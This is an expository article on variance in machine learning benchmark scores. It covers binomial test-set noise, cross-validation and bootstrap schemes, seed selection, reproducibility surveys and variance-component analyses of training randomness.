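# Variance in machine learning benchmarks: random splits, repeated partitions and what they change

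## What does a benchmark score estimate?

A machine learning benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that researchers share so they can compare methods on the same task. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data into a training part and a test part as the one trick the field depends on. A method learns from the training part and is scored on the test part, often by the percentage of examples it gets right. The makers of a benchmark usually publish one fixed division, the official split, which everyone in the comparison uses.

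A method's benchmark score depends partly on luck. A different split of the same data would have produced a different score, and so would other random choices during training. Anything that changes the score through chance or an arbitrary decision is a source of variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) argued that a score is one draw of a random variable, and that common practice takes too little account of how much the next draw might differ. On that view, a score is an estimate, and the quantity it estimates depends on what the reader wants to know.

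### A small example

The Iris dataset, an old teaching example, holds measurements of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. The task is to predict a flower's species from its measurements. One simple method, k-nearest neighbours, finds the k training flowers most similar to a new flower and predicts the most common species among them.

The researcher has to choose k because it is a hyperparameter, a setting that training does not learn, like the learning rate of a neural network. Trying several values and keeping the best is called hyperparameter tuning, and it needs separate data. If the researcher picks k by its accuracy on the test flowers, the chosen value will have scored best partly by luck on those flowers, and the reported accuracy will be too high. The usual remedy is to split the data into three parts, say 90 flowers for training, 30 for validation and 30 for testing. The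 researcher fits the method to the training set with k = 1, 3 and 5, scores each version on the validation set, and keeps the best k. The researcher then refits the method on the 120 training and validation flowers together and scores it once on the test set. This whole procedure, including the search for k, is called the pipeline.

The randomness comes from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed reproduces the same shuffle of the flowers. Nearest neighbours uses no randomness beyond that shuffle, except perhaps to break ties. A neural network also starts from random weights and is trained on its examples in random order, so training on the same 120 flowers with a different seed generally produces a slightly different network.

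Random splitting alone can give the training and test sets quite different class proportions. In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) shows one random split of Iris into 100 training and 50 test flowers. The training set received 38 setosa, 28 versicolor and 34 virginica, and the test set received 12, 22 and 16. Versicolor was therefore the least common species in the training set and the most common in the test set. Stratified splitting prevents this imbalance by keeping the class proportions the same in every part, but chance still determines which individual flowers go into each part.

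### Three different errors

Suppose the finished model misclassifies 2 of the 30 test flowers, an error of 6.7%. Statisticians call an average error a risk, and this one, which anybody can compute, is the empirical risk. For a model h and a test set T of m examples, each with inputs x and true label y, it is

R̂(h, T) = (1/m) × Σ e(h(x), y)

where e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the sum runs over the examples in T. Other tasks use other error measures, such as the squared gap between a predicted and an actual price.

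The same model also has an error rate over all the irises it could ever meet. This is the model's expected risk,

R(h) = E e(h(x), y)

where E stands for the average over examples (x, y) drawn from the whole population. Nobody has the population, so nobody can compute this exactly. It is a definite number all the same, and for the model above it might be 4% or 9%.

Now let another botanist collect 120 irises and run the same pipeline on them with another seed. The outcome is a different model with a different expected risk. Averaging over all the training sets S of n examples that somebody might have collected, and over all the random choices ξ made in tuning and training, gives the pipeline's expected risk:

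R_P(n) = E R(P(S, ξ))

Here P(S, ξ) is the model that the pipeline builds from S under those choices. The formula includes n because most pipelines improve with more data. A researcher who trains on half the dataset and tests on the other half measures how well the pipeline performs with half the data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that this result can underestimate the performance of a final model trained on the whole dataset.

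Names for these quantities vary, which causes some confusion. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call the error of one model on new data its "risk" and the average over training sets the "expected risk". They put "the" in quotation marks because they found that even papers proposing error bars for the generalization error often don't specify which of the two the error bars are for.

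A hospital that buys a trained diagnostic model needs to know that model's expected risk. It doesn't need to know whether the vendor's method would have done worse on another training set. A researcher who claims that method A beats method B needs the pipeline's expected risk, because other people will run A on their own data with their own seeds, and the claim covers models that haven't been trained yet. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, make the same distinction between a practitioner deploying a specific model and a researcher comparing fitting algorithms. Since the research literature is mostly about algorithms, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, take the average over training sets and random states as the proper target of a research benchmark.

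They also count tuning as part of what the benchmark measures, provided it uses only training data. If a search picks a value of k that did well on the validation flowers only by luck, the resulting loss on new flowers is part of how that pipeline performs, and a fair comparison should include it. Bouthillier and colleagues include the same idea in their model of benchmarking, where ξ covers randomness in both the hyperparameter search and training.

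Both the hospital and the researcher have only the empirical risk to go on. Its distance from the researcher's target breaks into two pieces:

R̂(h, T) − R_P(n) = (R̂(h, T) − R(h)) + (R(h) − R_P(n))

The left-hand bracket is test-set noise, which depends on the examples that happen to be in the test set. The right-hand bracket is training variation, which depends on the model the pipeline happened to produce. If the test set is independent of the model, test-set noise averages to zero for any model, so the two terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. The hospital has to account only for test-set noise, while the researcher has to account for both. Which term is larger depends on the method. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues write that test-set noise usually dominates for stable methods such as linear regression.

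### How noisy is a finite test set?

For accuracy, a short calculation gives the size of test-set noise. Take a trained model that answers correctly with probability p on an example drawn at random from the population. Score each test item 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of this score is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average of the squared score is also p, and the variance of one item is p − p² = p(1−p). Variances of independent items add, which makes the variance of the number of correct answers among n items np(1−p). Accuracy is that number divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1−p)/n, and the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is therefore

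√(p(1−p)/n)

The count of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, which gives the binomial model its name. At 90% accuracy, p(1−p) is 0.09. With 1,000 test items, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √0.00009, or about 0.95 percentage points; with 10,000 items it is 0.3 points. Ten times the data improves precision only about threefold, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n. A 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard deviations to either side, so a measured 90% on 1,000 items is compatible with a true accuracy from about 88.1% to 91.9%. Many differences between competing methods are smaller than that.

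Scores from small test sets are much noisier. For the iris model with 28 of 30 correct, the standard deviation is about 4.6 points, and the 95% interval computed from it runs past 100%, which shows that the bell-curve approximation behind the 1.96 has failed. An exact binomial interval runs from about 78% to 99%. At a perfect score, the simple formula wrongly puts the noise at zero. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) reports exact intervals for this reason. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the exact interval runs from about 88% to 100%.

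The derivation assumed that the items are independent. If errors cluster, the true spread is wider than the formula suggests. Baygin and colleagues describe a study with 600 short brain recordings from 30 people, and write that it has 30 independent units for a claim about new patients. At 90% accuracy, the formula gives a spread of 1.2 points with n = 600 and 5.5 points with n = 30. The true spread lies between these, depending on how strongly errors on the same person's recordings are correlated.

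Bouthillier and colleagues compared the binomial model with the spread they observed on three classification tasks when they redrew the data many times, and found a reasonable match. They concluded that the limited size of the test set explains most of the variation due to data sampling. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models, with five draws of 100 questions in each of 32 combinations of model, benchmark and numerical precision. The observed standard deviation differed from the binomial one by more than 2 points in only three combinations. This is limited support for the binomial model, because with five draws an observed standard deviation can easily fall anywhere between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true one, so the check would miss all but large departures.

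A binomial interval treats the trained model as fixed, so it covers the hospital's uncertainty about that model but omits training variation, which the researcher also needs to measure. The researcher can't estimate that variation from a single model's answers and has to train again on other data.

### Three ways to reuse one dataset

Researchers usually have only one dataset. In a resampling scheme, they divide it many times, train and test a new model on each division, and average the scores. Ten examples, numbered 1 to 10, are enough to show how the common schemes work.

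K-fold cross-validation splits the data into K equal parts and tests on each part once, after training on all the others. With ten examples and K = 5, a shuffle might produce the pairs {3, 8}, {1, 10}, {5, 6}, {2, 9} and {4, 7}. The pipeline trains on the eight examples outside {3, 8} and predicts those two, then trains on the eight outside {1, 10}, and so on through five models, until every example has been tested once. Increasing K means training more models and testing each on fewer examples.

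Repeated random splitting, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, removes that tie. The researcher fixes the sizes, say eight examples for training and two for testing, and draws as many independent splits as computing time allows. The first test set might be {2, 7} and the next {2, 9}. Example 2 is then tested twice, while others may never be tested. After five such splits, each example has a 0.8⁵ chance, about one in three, of never having been in a test set. The splits overlap, so their scores are not independent evidence. Raschka applied this method to the Iris dataset, using a three-nearest-neighbours classifier and 50 splits. With 75 flowers in each part, the average accuracy was 95%. With 135 for training and 15 for testing, it was 96%, presumably because the training sets were larger, but the individual scores varied more, as expected when each test flower is worth 6.7 percentage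 points.

Out-of-bootstrap evaluation draws the training set with replacement. Ten draws from ten examples might give 4, 4, 1, 9, 7, 1, 10, 3, 4, 7. The pipeline trains on that list, including the repeats, and the examples that were never drawn (2, 5, 6 and 8) form the test pool. The probability that a given example is missed is 9/10 for one draw and (9/10)¹⁰, or about 35%, for all ten. For large datasets it approaches 36.8%, so each model trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples, which tends to make the estimate pessimistic. Bouthillier and colleagues chose this scheme for their experiments because it lets them vary the number of repetitions without changing the size of the training set, and because they think it better imitates drawing independent datasets from the population.

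### One dataset is not the population

It remains an imitation. The pipeline's expected risk is an average over fresh datasets, and a resampling scheme averages over divisions of the dataset at hand. Bouthillier and colleagues write the two as separate formulas. The resampling version, for a dataset D, is

μ(D) = E R̂(P(S, ξ), T)

where the average runs over random divisions of D into a training part S and a test part T, and over the random choices ξ.

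Suppose the 150 irises happen to include few specimens on the borderline between versicolor and virginica. Every split draws on those same flowers, so the average score over a thousand random splits would be very stable but would make the pipeline look better than it is. Another botanist's 150 flowers would give a different average. As Baygin and colleagues explain, repeated partitions capture the variation that comes from the split, given the dataset, but miss the variation between datasets. Repeated random splitting is still unbiased, because μ(D), averaged over all the datasets that might have been collected, equals the pipeline's expected risk at the training size used, as Eve and colleagues set out. But more splits cannot remove the part of the estimate's spread that comes from the dataset.

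If the hospital were buying an ordinary linear regression model, cross-validation on the vendor's data would not describe that particular model, as Bates and colleagues proved. They assume Gaussian noise with constant variance. Under that assumption, once the inputs are given, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, the gaps between the fitted line and the data. The model's true error depends only on the coefficients and the cross-validation estimate only on the residuals, so for given inputs the estimate carries no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than usual. It is a better estimate of the average error over training sets. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues add that the difference between the model's own error and that average is often too small to matter for an error bar, though it can be substantial for flexible methods such as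 random forests with many input variables.

A test set that played no part in building the model is a more direct way to estimate the hospital's number. The estimate is unbiased for that exact model, and the binomial error bar applies to it. However, whoever trains the model has to leave out examples that might have improved it.

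## Can a result be exactly repeatable and still not hold?

A researcher trains several neural networks on a benchmark's official split, ranks them by test accuracy and concludes that the top one is best. When the researcher later retrains them on the same data, a different network comes first, because the seed was not set and each network started from new random weights. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) begins with this scenario and then questions the usual remedy, which is to set the seed to an arbitrary number. Anyone who runs the code with that seed should get the same ranking. But the ranking is still just as sensitive to the seed, and the researcher can no longer see that, so the conclusion may fail for many other seeds.

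### Three kinds of reproducibility

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent take three terms from Goodman and colleagues (2016), who wrote about research in general, and adapt them to computing. To illustrate all three with an invented example, suppose a paper reports that network A reads 99.6% of handwritten digits correctly and network B 99.5%, and concludes that A is better at reading digits.

Methods reproducibility means reusing the original code gives the same results. Another laboratory downloads the code, runs it with the published seed and gets 99.6% and 99.5% again.

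Results reproducibility means that a reimplementation produces statistically similar values. The laboratory writes its own version of A from the paper's description, trains it with other seeds and gets 99.4%. Whether that counts as similar depends on how much A's score normally varies, so someone must have measured that variation. Bouthillier and colleagues wrote in 2019 that deep learning papers seldom gave confidence intervals, which made this kind of reproducibility hard to achieve.

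Inferential reproducibility means that researchers can draw the same conclusion from a different experimental setup. For example, the laboratory collects digits from other writers, and A wins again. If B wins instead, the conclusion as stated was wrong or too broad, even though every number in the original paper was correct. The failure can still be useful, because it may show, for instance, that A is better only on small datasets.

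### Ten architectures and ten seeds

To see how misleading a single run can be, the three researchers trained ten image-classification architectures: LeNet (a small network from 1998), MobileNetV2, and two sizes each of VGG, ResNet, PreActResNet and DenseNet. They used six datasets: handwritten characters (MNIST and EMNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). They trained each architecture ten times on each dataset, each time with a new seed for the initial weights and the order of the training images.

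Results also depend on the hyperparameters, and the literature had no recommended settings for most pairs of architecture and dataset. The researchers therefore ran two scenarios meant to bracket ordinary practice. In one, every architecture used the settings that the inventors of ResNets had published for them, which should have favoured ResNets. In the other, an automatic search tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately for each architecture and dataset, with the same budget for all. The whole study used as much computing as 7,000 full training runs.

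On MNIST, the ranking of eight of the architectures changed greatly between sets of runs, while on CIFAR-100 their ranking was much steadier. This is probably because the MNIST error rates are so close together. In the researchers' histograms, they run from roughly 0.3% to 0.75%, so on 10,000 test images the networks differ by a few dozen mistakes at most, and a new seed can easily reverse the order of two of them. CIFAR-100 errors run from roughly 36% to 48%, which leaves room for large gaps between architectures. But the researchers point out that nobody can know which kind of dataset they have without training each network more than once. Tuning did not remove the problem either, since the scores of different architectures overlapped about as much in the tuned scenario as in the borrowed one.

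They then imitated the common practice of judging each architecture by one run. For each dataset, they picked one of each architecture's ten runs at random, ranked the architectures, and repeated this 1,000 times. Pooled over the datasets, the rankings tended to favour PreActResNets over ResNets, as earlier work had claimed, but by less. The larger VGG beat the smaller one on every dataset, while the larger ResNets did not beat the smaller ones. The pooled rankings are weaker evidence about seeds than the contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-100, because an architecture's rank varies partly by luck and partly because it really is better on some datasets than on others. Repeating the random picks 1,000 times also adds no information beyond the original ten runs.

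The researchers note that they studied only image classification and that their choice of optimiser may have suited some architectures better than others. They also kept the splits fixed and ran only one hyperparameter search for each architecture and dataset, so their results don't include the variation from either. At an error rate of 0.5%, a network makes about 50 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images, and the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of about 7, although part of that noise would affect all the networks alike. Bouthillier and a larger group measured these other sources of variation in 2021.

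Newer work has run into the same problem. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a language model's internal activity into simpler features, and *SAEBench* is a benchmark for comparing them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared variants of one kind of autoencoder over three training seeds on 34 of the benchmark's metrics. On nine metrics the same variant scored best with all three seeds, and on another nine a different variant scored best each time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had been comparing ways of fine-tuning a language model using one run of each. After rerunning with only the seed changed, the team concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

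A result can be exactly repeatable and still come from too few runs to support a conclusion. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) reanalysed an earlier comparison that ran each of two training methods twice, and they reproduced the published numbers exactly. The methods' average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. However, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods were within 0.01 of each other. An 80% chance would have taken about twelve runs each, even if the methods were truly identical.

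### Lucky seeds

A fixed seed is more misleading if somebody chose it because it scored well. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed gave 89.01% and the best 90.83%. Picard said computer vision researchers would widely regard this gap as significant. The best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve with this average and spread would be about 90.9%, so chance alone could explain the winning seed's score.

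Picard worried more about researchers searching over seeds by accident, since few would try 10,000 on purpose. Researchers change details of a method many times before they publish, and each rerun is another random draw, even if the change does nothing. With the spread Picard measured, the best of 20 useless changes would score about 0.4 points above the average. Reviewers may then select again by preferring the papers with the highest scores. Picard claimed only that many of the results in these papers are probably overstated, not that the methods fail to work.

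Picard also thought that some seeds were intrinsically better than others, but later evidence on ordinary accuracy suggests otherwise. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did well on one test set did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of 3.1%. Most of a high-scoring seed's advantage in that study was luck on particular test examples. The 2026 paper studied certified robustness, which concerns proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. It found correlations between test sets of 96.3% and 45.5%, so at least some of the difference between seeds was real.

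Choosing a seed can be legitimate. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. If the researcher does this on validation data, the search is part of the pipeline, like the choice of k for the irises, and the test score is still a fair estimate of performance. But a comparison is unfair if one method gets fifty seeds and the other gets one. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, found that the best of many runs scored substantially higher on validation data than a single run would on average, especially on small datasets. There is also no good seed that everyone could adopt. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds, including the popular 42, and found none that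 was consistently better.

### What papers report

In *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked authors at the two conferences how they ran their experiments; 35.6% responded for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR. Varoquaux summarised the answers as showing that studies typically reported four results per model and task, and that about half used a different seed for each experiment. Four results give only a rough idea of the spread, and actual practice may have been worse than the survey suggests, since authors who cared about method were perhaps more willing to reply.

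NeurIPS 2019 also required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with each submission. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 36% answered that error bars did not apply to their results, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical.

Sharing has improved since then. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. This makes methods reproducibility easier, but it does not show whether the conclusions hold. The seven items they counted do not include the number of runs or error bars, and a paper got the same credit for describing its splits whether it used one official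 split or full cross-validation.

The recent figures on repeated runs come from narrower fields. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 randomly sampled papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. The most common number of replications was one, in 26 studies, while six studies used 100. Of the 83 papers that had some repetition, through cross-validation or otherwise, only 32 reported how much the results varied. About 45% of the papers used statistical tests.

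In surgical AI, most papers report some measure of spread but rarely explain it. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) covers 46 papers, of which 39.1% reported no variability or uncertainty. One paper gave confidence intervals and one gave the variability across runs. Of the papers that reported a standard deviation, 81% did not explain how they calculated it, so a reader could not tell whether it described variation across patients, splits or seeds. Neither review shows how common repeated runs are at the leading AI conferences.

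The NeurIPS checklist has become more specific about error bars. In 2021, its only question about statistics was whether authors reported them, for example with respect to the random seed. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, mocks the conference's later "obsession with statistics" but calls that question "not the worst question in the world", because it is good to check whether a result is stable. Under the current guidelines, which Eve and colleagues reproduce, authors should state which factors their error bars capture, such as the train/test split. Authors can still comply with error bars that cover only the seed, as long as they say so.

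Coding agents now make it possible to check papers in bulk. In a 19-day event, 1,221 participants used them to examine 2,226 papers accepted at ICML 2026, another leading conference. According to a summary of Abid's blog post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim, and 23% had at least one falsified or contested claim. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. These figures are rough, because an automated judge assessed the attempts and some tests ran only at limited scale.

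### Why fix seeds at all?

Setting seeds is still useful. A programmer looking for a bug needs the run to fail the same way again. A reader with the code and the seed can check that a published number came from that code. Pineau and colleagues note that verifying a result with the original code is much easier than producing it from scratch.

In their 2019 paper, Bouthillier and colleagues say that exact repetition mainly helps exploratory research, where people want to build quickly on one another's ideas. Research that tests a hypothesis needs conclusions that still hold when the setup changes. Their example is batch normalisation, a technique from 2015 that made deeper networks easier to train. Its inventors' experiments were too limited to establish their explanation of why it worked. Later research debunked the explanation but confirmed that the technique helps. Bouthillier and colleagues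 defend both kinds of research and object only that deep learning had too little hypothesis testing.

One seed may sometimes be enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, defends a single-seed measurement that changed by only about 1.6 percentage points across the sampling temperatures tested. It does not extend this defence to a two-point accuracy gain from training or to a claim that a method is stable across runs. Even the narrower argument needs care, because all the measurements in one run use the same trained model, so their agreement cannot show how much a second one would differ.

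Running many seeds and recording each one makes every run repeatable and also shows the spread across runs. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) lists its ten seeds, 42 to 51, and runs seven methods on nine datasets with each, for 630 runs in all. Each seed sets the training-validation split, the initial weights and the data order. Some GPU operations can still give slightly different results on different machines, so the paper claims statistical rather than bit-for-bit reproducibility. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses five named seeds, logs the software versions and releases the values for each seed, so readers can calculate the spread themselves.

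Good records also let an auditor check some things without retraining. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), the log for each run includes a digital fingerprint of the editable program files, taken just before the run starts. If the fingerprints match across seeds, an unnoticed edit to those files cannot explain why the scores differ. If one seed controls the split, the initial weights and the data order, the log cannot separate their effects. To separate them, the researcher has to give each source its own seed and vary the seeds one at a time.

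## Which sources of variation move the score most?

Bouthillier and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in 2021 on five tasks, using about eight years of GPU time. A VGG11 network classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10. BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and predicted whether one piece of text follows from another (RTE). A network built on a pretrained ResNet18 labelled every pixel of the PascalVOC photographs. For the fifth task, a small network with one hidden layer predicted how strongly protein fragments bind to MHC class I molecules, which help immune cells recognise infected cells.

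### The 2021 measurements

The researchers first set the hyperparameters to reasonable values. Then, for each source of variation, they trained 200 times, changing only the seed for that source. They did this for the initial weights, the order of the training examples, data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) and, using out-of-bootstrap evaluation, the data sample.

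As a control, the researchers trained 200 times with every seed fixed, because GPU arithmetic can differ slightly from run to run. Holding the hardware, drivers and software constant made most tasks exactly repeatable, but not image segmentation, so the paper reports numerical noise for that task only.

In a separate experiment on tuning, the researchers compared random search, grid search and Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. They ran each method 20 times per task, with up to 200 trials per run and all the training seeds fixed. Grid search involves no chance, but the choice of grid is arbitrary, so they randomly shifted the ends of each setting's range by up to half a grid step.

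Redrawing the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Data order caused about as much as the initial weights, and so did tuning, when averaged over the three methods. Longer searches would probably not have reduced the variance from tuning, since the spread between searches usually settled within 50 trials, though the researchers expected larger search spaces to behave differently. These figures are too rough to rank the smaller sources, because a standard deviation calculated from 20 searches is uncertain by about 16%, and one from 200 runs by about 5%.

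At the time, researchers who repeated their experiments usually varied only the initial weights, so they measured one of the smaller sources of variation and left out the largest.

Redrawing the data moved the score most, largely because test sets are small. As the first section described, the resulting spread roughly matched the binomial model on the three classification tasks. RTE has only about 2,500 text pairs. With 250 of them for testing and an accuracy of 70%, the binomial standard deviation is 2.9 points. With 10,000 test examples and the same accuracy, it would be 0.46 points. The sources of variation could therefore rank differently on a benchmark with a much larger test set.

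### Are published gains larger than the noise?

Bouthillier and colleagues also compared the noise with progress reported on Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark records. They plotted published results by year and marked which improvements on the previous best were larger than chance would readily explain. Some but not all were, and the typical improvement was of the same order as the noise.

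According to a later section of the paper, the average published improvement was about 2.0 standard deviations of a single score. When two methods each have one independent run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires a gap of 1.645 × √2, or about 2.3, single-score standard deviations, which is slightly more than the average improvement.

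The comparison is approximate because the researchers measured the noise on their own models, not the record holders. Binomial noise shrinks as accuracy rises, from 0.3 points at 90% accuracy to 0.1 points at 99% on 10,000 images. Methods tested on the same official split also share some sampling error, which partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But published gains probably overstate the real ones, for the reasons Picard gave.

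### Why the sources do not add up

The variances from separate sources do not sum to the total variance, as Bouthillier and colleagues pointed out. Suppose there are two sets of initial weights and two data orders. The first set of weights scores 90% with the first order and 92% with the second, and the second set scores 92% and 90%. Changing either the weights or the order while holding the other fixed moves the score by two points. Yet each set of weights and each order averages 91%. The score depends entirely on the combination of weights and order, which statisticians call an interaction.

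In general, the total variance from two independent sources A and B has three parts:

V = V_A + V_B + V_AB

V_A is the variance of A's average effect, V_B is the same for B, and V_AB is the variance from their interaction. Varying A while holding B fixed gives a variance of V_A + V_AB on average, and varying B while holding A fixed gives V_B + V_AB. Adding these two variances therefore counts the interaction twice.

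*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports how much an image generator's FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, changed with the initial weights, the data and the random noise used in training. If the three sources acted independently, the separate measurements would imply a total standard deviation of about 0.50. Varying all three together gave 0.44, so adding the separate variances overstated the total variance by about 29%.

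Interactions can be much larger than that. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) analysed 175 pretraining runs that varied the amount of Arabic text and two hyperparameters. The amount of text explained 58% of the variance in validation loss, one of the hyperparameters explained 4%, and the interaction between the two explained 37%. These factors were set deliberately rather than at random, but their shares of the variance are calculated the same way. Testing that hyperparameter with only one amount of text could give a misleading idea of how much it matters.

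Researchers have blamed the wrong source of variation because they ignored interactions between sources. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and earlier work had reported that the order of the examples consistently matters. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) measured each source while averaging out the effects of the others, and found that sensitivity to order was not consistent and depended on the number of classes and the wording of the prompt.

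Another limitation of the 2021 design is that each out-of-bootstrap draw changes the training set and the test set together, so the largest source of variation combines test-set noise with the effect of training on different examples. Separating the two would have required redrawing the training set while keeping the test set fixed. The BERT results don't measure variation from pretraining, because every run started from the same pretrained model and a new initialisation seed changed only the final classification layer.

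### Splitting the variance into components

Variance component analysis estimates how sources of variation interact as well as their separate effects. The researcher runs many combinations of settings, rather than varying one source while the others stay fixed, and fits a statistical model to all the scores. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends linear mixed-effects models for this. These models can treat seeds and test items as random samples from larger populations, and they estimate how much of the variance comes from each.

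Hagmann and colleagues applied the method to BART+R3F, a way of fine-tuning a language model to summarise text. Its inventors had left open the choice between three values of a regularisation parameter λ and two types of random noise. Hagmann and colleagues trained every combination with five seeds, 30 models in all, and scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1). Differences between the articles explained 55.8% of the variance, because some are harder to summarise than others. λ explained 15.0%, the seed 0.7% and the type of noise 0.3%. The remaining 27.1% includes any interactions that the statistical model did not estimate separately.

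Whether BART+R3F beat the older method depended on the choice of λ. When Hagmann and colleagues compared the best model of each kind, BART+R3F won by 44.72 to 44.15, but across all 30 settings it lost by 41.06 to 44.15. They also found that the ROUGE-2 score, which measures overlap in word pairs, was lower with λ = 0.1, and that the drop was larger on easier texts.

The percentages describe the scores of individual summaries, but a benchmark score is an average. Averaging over 1,000 summaries divides the variance due to the articles by 1,000, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.3 ROUGE points. Averaging doesn't reduce the variation due to the seed, which has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, or to λ, which has a standard deviation of about 5 points. A source that explains less than 1% of the variance in single-item scores can therefore affect the average more than the choice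 of test items does.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares reinforcement-learning agents on different maps, gives the interaction between seed and test item its own component. With maps as the test items, the variance of a method's average score over s seeds, m items and r evaluations of each item follows from the model:

σ²_seed / s + σ²_item / m + σ²_seed×item / (s·m) + σ²_noise / (s·m·r)

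The first term reflects real differences in quality between models trained with different seeds. The second arises because some items are harder for every model, and the third because models succeed on different items, even when they are equally good overall. The last, evaluation noise, arises when the same model gives different outcomes on the same item. A larger test set shrinks every term except the first.

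### Do some seeds produce better models?

The first and third terms both make scores differ between runs on a fixed test set. To separate them, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different seeds. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The quarter that did best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so high scores hardly carried over to other test images.

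To estimate the real differences, Jordan calculated how often each test image fooled the networks. Suppose image i fools a fraction ε_i of them, and each network's errors on different images are independent of one another. The variance between runs would then be

Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i) / n²

for a test set of n images. For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Any variance beyond that means that some networks make more errors across the board. Jordan proved that this excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the networks' expected risk. The resulting standard deviation was 0.033 points. So real differences in quality accounted for only about a twentieth of the variance between runs, and nearly all the rest was luck on particular test images.

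Jordan also explained why this luck should be expected. If a fraction q of the networks label an example positive in a two-class task, and the networks as a group are calibrated, then a fraction q of such examples really are positive. The average error on each of these examples is 2q(1 − q), and the variance of the error between runs is half that, q(1 − q). For a test set of n examples, the variance of the error rate between runs is therefore about the average error rate divided by 2n, if real differences between the networks are negligible. This formula predicted the observed spread very closely across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10.

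In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 to find out what makes runs differ, with 100 runs for each source of variation. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for data augmentation and 0.22 for numerical noise from the GPU software. Varying everything at once gave 0.26. The error bars are about 0.02, so these figures are hard to tell apart.

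Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both ended near 90% accuracy, but they were different networks. Repeating this with other weights produced almost as much spread as varying all the sources together. The researchers concluded that training is extremely sensitive to small changes, so any source that alters the weights at all produces roughly the same amount of variation.

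The two accounts are compatible, and Jordan's experiments support both. Over 4,000 runs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when all the sources varied. Multiplying one initial weight by 1.001 made two networks disagree on 5.14% of the test images, nearly as many as with different seeds (5.19%). This instability takes time to develop. After one epoch of training, varying any single source gave 25–40% less variation than varying all of them. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studies the same instability by holding all the randomness of training fixed and slightly changing the initial weights.

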